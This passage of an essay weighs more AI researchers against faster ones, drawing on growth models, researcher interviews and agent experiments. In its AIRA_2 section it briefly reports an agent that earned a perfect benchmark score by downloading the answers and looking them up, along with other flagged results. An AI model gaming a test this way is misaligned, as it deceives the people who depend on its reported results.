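where b is between 0 and 1 and measures how strictly the experiments hold everything else back. Setting b to 1 gives Amdahl's law. Jones often uses b = 0.5 as an example. At that value, 1% waiting still allows a gain of about 5,800, and the groups tie at λ = 0.75 instead of 0.4. The sped-up researcher does about 76 times as many experiments as before and puts more than 300 times as much thought into each.

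Jones's formula uses shares of spending, so applying it to time is questionable, and nobody has measured b for mathematics or computer science. But the difference between 100 and 5,800 shows how much the result depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. In this scenario, companies would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

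The researchers estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take under these conditions. Dividing the normal time by their answers gives these speedups:

| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | no estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times | no estimate |
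| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times | no estimate |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the five thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink. One expected the easy gains to run out unless computing power grew too. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to arrive within three to ten years, and thought the copies would find it much sooner.

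If we ignore the extra copies, we can use Amdahl's law to estimate from these answers the share of research time spent waiting. A 2-fold gain at 30 times the speed implies a share of 48%, and a 20-fold gain implies about 2%. The copies presumably help, so the real shares are probably higher. But even at 48% and 2%, running the minds 100,000 times as fast would raise the gains only to about 2.1-fold and 58-fold. The groups would then tie at a λ of 0.06 or 0.35, so for machine learning the large group looks better under nearly every estimate of λ.

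The interviews are weak evidence about the exact numbers. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and says they probably represent people who expect fairly fast AI progress. The interviews were also in March 2024, when AI systems could do much less research than they can now.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse an AI company would do if its employees were slower. They compare three hypothetical companies that use the same total computing power, about ten million years of work by one H100, an AI chip.

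| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that hires quickly | The level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. He argues that if cutting labour slows progress that much, adding a similar amount of labour should speed it up by a similar amount. He expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

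A 20-fold speedup already allows for large losses. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the 50-fold increase in staff as if λ were 0.3, so it roughly triples effective labour. Together with the 50-fold increase in speed, this gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting its better researchers. The 20-fold speedup is about an eighth of that.

The argument assumes that the two jumps are alike, and they may not be. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times its usual water may not grow much more. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this example and doubt that it applies. They point out that AI researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much computing power as in 2012, which suggests that today's balance between labour and computing power isn't special.

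Others object that SlowCorp would fail because its employees wouldn't know how to use 625,000 chips each, since people developed today's methods for a very different ratio of chips to researchers. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have automated much more of its testing and might do far better. If so, SlowCorp's failure is weaker evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

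The comparison also leaves out waiting time. AutomatedCorp has 50 years, so it could spend five of them on a training run using 50,000 chips. A real company with sped-up researchers would need 2.5 million chips to finish the same run in a tenth of a year, and that would work only if the run could be split across that many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore tell readers to ignore any advantage from longer computing time. That is reasonable for a question about labour and the total amount of computing power, but it makes the 20-fold guess weak evidence about experiments that can't be hurried. The omission matters even more at 100,000 times human speed than at 50 times.

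### What can she do while she waits?

In *Agent level parallelism*, Mayer argues that waiting would slow sped-up researchers much less than people expect. His example is an em that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain. It could think or plan while an experiment runs, and many interesting experiments are short. If the experiment is a computation, the em's owner could switch it off and use its hardware to run the experiment faster. The owner could also switch between ems, always running whichever has the most useful thinking to do.

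A sped-up researcher can easily plan ahead while an experiment runs. Suppose each experiment takes an hour, which feels like eleven years to her, and has two possible results that determine what she tries next. A chain of ten experiments has 1,024 possible outcomes. If she spends a subjective day preparing for each outcome, she finishes in less than three subjective years, well before the first experiment ends.

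But the ten experiments still take ten hours, because planning removes only the pauses between them, and at her speed those pauses were already tiny. To save more time, she has to run experiments before she knows which ones she will need. She might need any of 1,023 experiments at some point in the chain. With 1,023 computers, she can run them all in the first hour and then look up the ten that matter. Each further experiment in the chain roughly doubles the number of computers she needs.

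A sped-up researcher can't guess ahead inside a training run, because each step starts from millions or billions of numbers that the previous step produced, and she can't prepare for every possibility. While she waits, she can improve her theory, which might make the next run unnecessary. That could be the most valuable use of the wait, but it depends on how well theory can predict what a trained network will do.

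She could also switch to other projects, as in the simulation argument. If each one-hour run is followed by thinking that would take an ordinary researcher an hour, she finishes that thinking in 0.036 seconds of wall-clock time, so she would need about 100,000 projects to stay busy. But no single project would move more than twice as fast as it would with an ordinary researcher who waited for every run.

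Smaller experiments would help more, provided they gave the same results as large ones. One of the five researchers Forethought interviewed warned that some methods work only at a large scale. For example, training on people's ratings of their answers improves large language models but may not have improved early ones such as GPT-2. The five disagreed widely about how much time could be saved by running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible. One thought the experimental part of a project would take about 5% less time, and another expected it to go ten times as fast.

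Even a small run needs a minimum number of steps, and they have to happen in order. Making the network smaller only shortens each step. If a run shrinks from 30 days to an hour, a sped-up researcher can do about 88,000 runs in a row in ten years instead of 121, but she still spends nearly all of her time waiting.

Pausing idle minds could free up a lot of hardware. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that each need about ten H100s to run at 50 times human speed. If the number of chips grew in proportion to speed, a mind at 100,000 times human speed would need 20,000 H100s. They estimate that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 with 15,000 hours of work by one H100, or about a week on 100 of them. A mind running at 100,000 times human speed would experience that week as 1,900 years. Pausing one such mind would free 20,000 chips, which could finish the run in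 45 minutes if the work divided perfectly among them. That is still almost nine years for a mind that keeps running.

The training run wouldn't divide perfectly across more chips, because its steps have to happen in order. If the run is already at the critical batch size, unlimited hardware for larger batches could at most halve the number of steps. Extra chips can also shorten each step by splitting up the network, until they spend most of their time passing results to one another. After that, pausing the mind saves electricity and spares her the boredom, but it doesn't shorten the ten wall-clock years.

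Switching between minds also avoids wasting hardware. While a fast mind waits for an experiment, the chips that run her could run 100,000 minds at ordinary speed, if the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed. The system's owner could use a few fast minds for long chains of thought, then switch to many slow ones while experiments run. But this doesn't shorten the experiments either.

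### Can thought replace computing power?

A researcher may be waiting for her experiment to finish or for a free computer. If both groups have the same number of computers, a shortage affects them equally, because they also have the same number of person-years. With a million computers running for ten years, each group has one computer-year for every 100 person-years. Progress then depends on whether extra thought can make up for fewer experiments.

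Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is computing power for research and L is labour, a standard formula is

effective research = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ sets how much weight computing power has. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace any amount of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on research, however much labour there is.

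In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated a σ of 2.58 from how four AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute one for the other.

They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power became cheaper. With this model, they estimated σ at about −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all.

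The difference is enormous when labour speeds up but computing power stays the same. If γ is one half and labour and computing power start out equal, 100,000 times as much labour gives about 32,000 times as much effective research when σ is 2.58, twice as much when σ is 0.5, and no gain when σ is zero.

The data are too limited to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, also relying on media reports, says that most of OpenAI's computing power that year went to experiments rather than to training runs or to running finished models.

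The estimates of σ would change if the ratio changes over time, but not if it is wrong by the same factor every year. The second model is especially vulnerable to a changing ratio. If research always gets a third of the training budget, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no real variation in that model's main input. However, if the first model was right, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the first estimate so much.

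A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raises the same objection to the three imaginary companies. The commenter argues that the number of experiments near the largest scale limits progress, and that this number hasn't grown ten-million-fold since 2012. A reply suggests that sped-up researchers could aim for smaller final models. Training with a thousandth of the computing power might lose them about four years of normal algorithmic progress, but they could then run many experiments at close to the final model's size. The commenter finds this plausible but doubts that researchers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

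*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It says the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause runaway AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of his model, so his simulations assume it isn't a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues treat this bottleneck as one of several reasons why better AI might add less to research than their main calculation suggests.

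### The shortest possible generation

Both groups might build AI systems that help build better ones. An AI system can't help design its successor until someone has finished building it, so this progress comes in rounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the time each round takes determines what kind of growth is possible. Most growth models, including the growth law with λ and β, treat progress as continuous.

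Let Aₙ be the ability of AI after n generations and Tₙ the time that the nth generation takes. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

and n generations take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. Some continuous models predict that ability goes to infinity by a certain date. In Ord's model, that can happen only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If there is any minimum time per generation, it can't happen, however much each generation improves on the last.

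Ord describes an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run on faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If a generation can never take less than a month, however, the total after ten years is 78 doublings. (That is still far more than real hardware could manage.)

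Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum, which differs between kinds of improvement. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, a better method of training one takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out quickly unless the slower ones continue too. Progress would speed up as AI took over the work, settle into fast exponential growth when the generation time stopped falling, and level off as AI approached some limit on its ability.

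The minimum time needed to produce each generation of AI limits how much faster thinking can help, but even a modest increase in the number of generations can be very valuable because improvements compound. Suppose each generation takes three months of thought at ordinary speed and then one month of training. The large slow group completes 30 generations in ten years. The small fast group does the three months of thinking in less than two minutes, so it completes almost 120. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the large group's AI improves about 17-fold and the small group's about 90,000-fold.

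To keep up, the large group's AI would have to improve by 46% per generation. That may be achievable, because the group can put four times as many person-years into each generation. It could also test several designs at once if it had enough computers, or divide the three months of thinking among more people. If that cut the thinking to one month, the group would complete 60 generations and need only a 21% improvement from each.

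## What do AI systems show about longer thinking and more copies?

Nobody can give people a million years to work, but anyone who runs a language model can choose between one long chain of reasoning and many short ones. Models write in tokens, so experimenters can fix the total number of tokens and change only how they are divided among chains. This directly tests the trade-off between more time and more researchers, though on problems that take minutes instead of years.

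*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls computation sequential if later steps depend on earlier ones, as in a long reasoning trace, and parallel if the runs are independent. Parallel runs produce many answers, so one has to be chosen, usually by a vote or a checker.

When copies of a model vote, the most common answer wins. If the model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, adding copies makes the vote more likely to go wrong, because the shares of the vote get closer to those percentages. If a checker can recognise a right answer, only one copy needs to find it. At the same 20% success rate, twenty independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes many attempts plus a checker as the standard parallel method.

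### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important machine learning problems need more serial computation, and that extra parallel computation alone can't replace it. They call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial if it isn't. The hypothesis therefore depends on the unproven belief that P and NC differ, which they state as an assumption.

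The theory applies to language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is, so a single pass has a fixed serial depth. When the model writes out its reasoning, it reads its earlier tokens before producing each new one, so the chain of serial steps can be as long as the problem requires.

The argument about mathematics is looser. We can represent a school word problem as a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and evaluating such networks in general is P-complete. But a real word problem has only a few layers. Liu and colleagues accept that their claims, like other P-completeness results, concern only the hardest cases, and that a parallel method might approximate the answer well enough. They also say that for problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation matters more than its order. Searching for proofs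 may be one of these problems.

Aggarwal and Welleck found that longer reasoning chains beat majority voting at the same token budget on four sets of math problems. This supports serial computation over voting, but voting is only one way to use many copies.

### Equal budgets, different results

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, ran a similar comparison with five open models on two years of a mathematics competition, AIME, and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens. In the sequential version, the model saw its earlier attempts and tried to improve on them. In the parallel version, it started afresh each time and the attempts voted. Averaging their results over all models and question sets gives:

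| Number of attempts | Each attempt builds on the last | Independent attempts with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% correct | 49% correct |
| 6 | 69% correct | 54% correct |
| 9 | 69% correct | 56% correct |

Building on earlier attempts beat voting in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. In the most extreme case, a model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems the first way and nine by voting.

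The 4,096-token limit probably explains part of this. No independent attempt can finish a problem that takes 10,000 tokens, but a model that sees its earlier work can continue from there. The large slow group has the same problem as the independent attempts when a proof takes eleven years. The experiment is less informative about problems that fit into a single attempt. More time also soon stopped helping, as going from six attempts to nine added nothing on average.

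*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also favours serial work. It tested whether models could carry out long series of steps without losing track. With the same number of tokens, voting among short answers helped slightly, but far less than reasoning step by step.

In other experiments, several parallel chains of thought did better than one long chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens per question. Splitting these among parallel chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than telling the model to keep thinking, and about 47% higher than forcing a single chain to an exact length. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a small model stopped improving once its single chain had 32,000 tokens, while a version that could think along several paths kept improving.

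The disagreement is partly about what "longer thinking" means. One common method blocks the model's stop signal and inserts the word "Wait", but a model that has the right answer may then abandon it. Sharma and Chopra instead asked the model for a better attempt.

The unfavourable results count less against the small fast group than they seem to, because a single model with a large budget can also abandon its chain of reasoning and start again. The results suggest that a long-lived researcher should do the same when she stops making progress.

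### What a checker changes

Voting works for AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can count matching answers. It doesn't work for proofs or programs, since two good ones may share almost no lines. Research therefore needs a checker, and a reliable one makes rare successes useful. If only one attempt in a million proves a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean can still identify the proof, which a vote would miss. Three million independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof.

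A checker matters even more when it can check each step along the way. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If nothing checks the proof until the end, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. If a checker confirms each step before the next begins, a lone worker needs about 40 tries at single steps, which is as much work as two full attempts. A crowd can try each step many times at once and finish in about 20 rounds. The large slow group can do this in ten years only if each round takes six months or less.

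Lean can't fully play this second role. It confirms that a step follows from the rules, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, so someone still has to judge which steps are promising.

An unreliable test can waste most of the extra work. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested a system of AI agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions, scoring it by the percentage of other entries it would have beaten. With eight agents and a hidden test that scored every program the same way, the system averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents tested their own programs and reported the results, it averaged about 57 at both times. An agent that tries many programs on a noisy test will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck, and later work then builds on it.

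Agents can also cheat. On a different set of 20 tasks, the system beat the best recorded result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of those. In one case, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the answers and looking them up in a table. Running more copies raises the chance of finding a good solution, but also of finding a way to fool the test.

### Teams of agents

Agents that talk to each other resemble a research group more closely than isolated attempts do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, keeping the tools, instructions and total computation the same.

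The best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game where each move limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Because the token budget was fixed, each team member had fewer tokens to think with and used some of them for messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent got more than 45% right.

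By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work first. These patterns are far from exact, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model still picked the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups they held back to test it.

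Machine-learning research seems to suit teams better than the planning game does. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, gave a team of nine agents and a single agent the same job, which was to improve a program that trains a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run. The team reached a certain level of loss after 34 experiments, and the single agent needed 65. Both then started from a program that the team had already improved. The team made seven more accepted changes in 93 experiments, while the single agent made none in 100. (One of the seven was a new measurement of the starting program, so six is a fairer count.)

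The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to a local optimum and never proposed the first change the team found. All the agents used the same model, so the team's advantage came from how it organised the work, including separate research directions and a shared list of dead ends. But the comparison matched only the number of experiments. The team used more tokens, so it also did more thinking per experiment.

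*AIRA_2* comes closer to the thought experiment because it varies both the number of agents and the hours they work. Each agent has its own GPU.

| Agents | Hours | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 59.9 |
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 63.5 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 72 | 576 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 72 | 288 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 76.0 |

At 24 GPU-hours, eight agents were slightly ahead of one, and the gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the early lead could be due to chance. Sharing mattered much more than the number of agents. Eight agents that shared nothing ended up barely ahead of a single agent with an eighth of the GPU time, and among teams that did share, eight agents did no better than four by the end.

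The *AIRA_2* researchers fitted a formula to these results, where N is the number of agents and t the number of hours:

score = 100g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

Time and agents enter the formula in the same way, so a fixed budget of C = N × t GPU-hours, with N agents running for t hours each, gives the best result when 2.631t equals 4.854N. The best number of agents is therefore about 0.74√C. For 144 GPU-hours, that means nine agents running for 16 hours each. With 100 times the budget, both the number of agents and the hours per agent should grow tenfold.

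If we treat a person-hour like a GPU-hour and apply the formula to a billion person-years, it gives an optimum of 2.2 million researchers working for about 460 years each. These numbers mean very little, because the data stop at eight agents and three days. But they illustrate how the best arrangement could fall between the two groups in the thought experiment.

Extra agents can also save calendar time without reducing the total work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ideas on its own robot and could copy successful methods from the others. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of doing a task. Gao and colleagues' team ran experiments 2.18 times as fast with four GPUs as with one. If research progress scaled the same way, λ would be about 0.56, but the 2.18 figure covers only experiment speed.

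### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents took a language model that had only its basic training and taught it to follow instructions about as well as the developer's own version. Across 500 jobs, the agents mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. They often checked the format of their data but rarely checked whether the data was correct, a habit that more copies wouldn't have fixed.

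Calculations that treat attempts as independent can be badly wrong when the attempts share a blind spot. Suppose a model succeeds on each hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts at a problem will almost always solve it. But suppose a blind spot keeps the model from ever solving nine in ten of the problems, and it succeeds once in 100 attempts on the rest. Its average success rate is still one in 1,000, but 10,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of them. Longer thinking may not help either, because the blind spot could last through the whole chain of thought.

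Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but he expects that developers will be able to train AI teams whose members differ more than people do. The 100 million people in the large slow group already differ from one another, so experiments with identical copies probably understate what that group could do.

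### Growing the population

Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of agents work on one problem for a fixed period. He suggests the problem of making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Because the problem and the period stay the same, the test could separate λ from β. Repeating it with better coordination tools would also show how far such tools raise the limit on how many researchers can be useful.

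METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a public contest to train a small model to a target loss on eight chips as fast as possible. This is a good problem to study because people have worked on it for a long time, and its history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took. By April 2026, AI agents had earned credit for four recent records.

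Nobody seems to have published a full run of Trammell's test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which two AI systems worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They did about 10,000 runs using 14,000 GPU-hours, or 19 months on one GPU. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

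In a later experiment, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet, partly because earlier agents may have focused too much on existing work. Some models did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method. Neither experiment increased the number of agents while holding everything else fixed, so neither can show when adding more agents stops helping.

Open problems in mathematics would be a harder test, but a count of solutions alone wouldn't show whether longer attempts or more attempts helped. If a model solved two of 70 open problems on a fixed budget and a total of five after further attempts, either could explain the three extra solutions. A useful comparison would give the same model the same total budget twice, once for a few long attempts and once for many short ones. Even then, with so few successes, a difference between two and five could easily be luck.

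### How fast can a copy think?

AI developers may soon have to choose between running many AI researchers and running fewer, faster ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems match those researchers at today's running costs. The developer could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, but only up to a limit.

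One early estimate put that point at 30,000 times human speed. It assumed that a model could produce a token every ten microseconds, or 100,000 a second, while a person speaks at about three tokens a second. But the ten microseconds applied to a single layer of the model, and the layers have to run one after another. The corrected estimate is one to ten milliseconds per token for the whole model. That is 100 to 1,000 tokens a second, or very roughly 100 times the speed of speech. (People may think faster than they talk, which would make the true ratio smaller.)

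At 100 times human speed, a mind gets 1,000 subjective years out of ten calendar years. The sped-up version of the thought experiment requires a million, so it needs minds about 1,000 times faster than this estimate allows.

Making each copy faster also reduces total output. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. This takes about as long for one copy as for many, because copies served at the same time share the read. Suppose the read takes ten milliseconds and the calculation adds a tenth of a millisecond per copy. The last column below treats the N copies as researchers with λ = 0.75, so it multiplies the speed of one copy by N^0.75.

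| Copies on the same hardware | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Effective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 | 511 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,581 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,091 | 1,617 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,901 | 990 |

Going from 100 copies to one doubles the speed but cuts total output by a factor of 50. In this made-up example, about 300 copies produce the most effective research. Spreading the model over more chips can increase the speed further, but only up to a point, as with training runs. The thought experiment gives both groups the same number of person-years, whereas an owner of AI systems usually has to give up some person-years for speed.

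### What are 330,000 fast copies worth?

AI 2027, a forecast written as a story about the near future, has a company running 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher at 57 times human speed in October 2027. In that month, they do

330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

of work. Spread over 100 researchers, this would be about 15,700 years each. Some readers wonder why building a superintelligence would take so much labour. One reply is that the copies may be worth far less than the total suggests. Perhaps having 3,300 times as many researchers is only as good as making 100 researchers 50 times as fast. The month's work would then be worth about 240 years of work by those 100 people. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. At λ = 0.75, it would be worth about 2,070 years.

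Each copy in the story experiences only 57/12, or 4.75, subjective years of thinking in the month, not 240 or 15,700. If part of the work is a chain of steps that would take one person 25 years, that part takes more than five months at this speed, however many copies there are. The company also has only one month of computing power for its experiments.

People disagree just as much about how much labour it would take to reach superintelligence after a breakthrough to a new kind of AI. One reader guesses it might take only dozens or hundreds of person-years, while another expects at least thousands. At full efficiency, 330,000 copies at this speed do 500 person-years of work in about 14 minutes. If the low guess is right, almost all of the delay comes from sequential steps and waiting for experiments, so more copies would barely shorten it.
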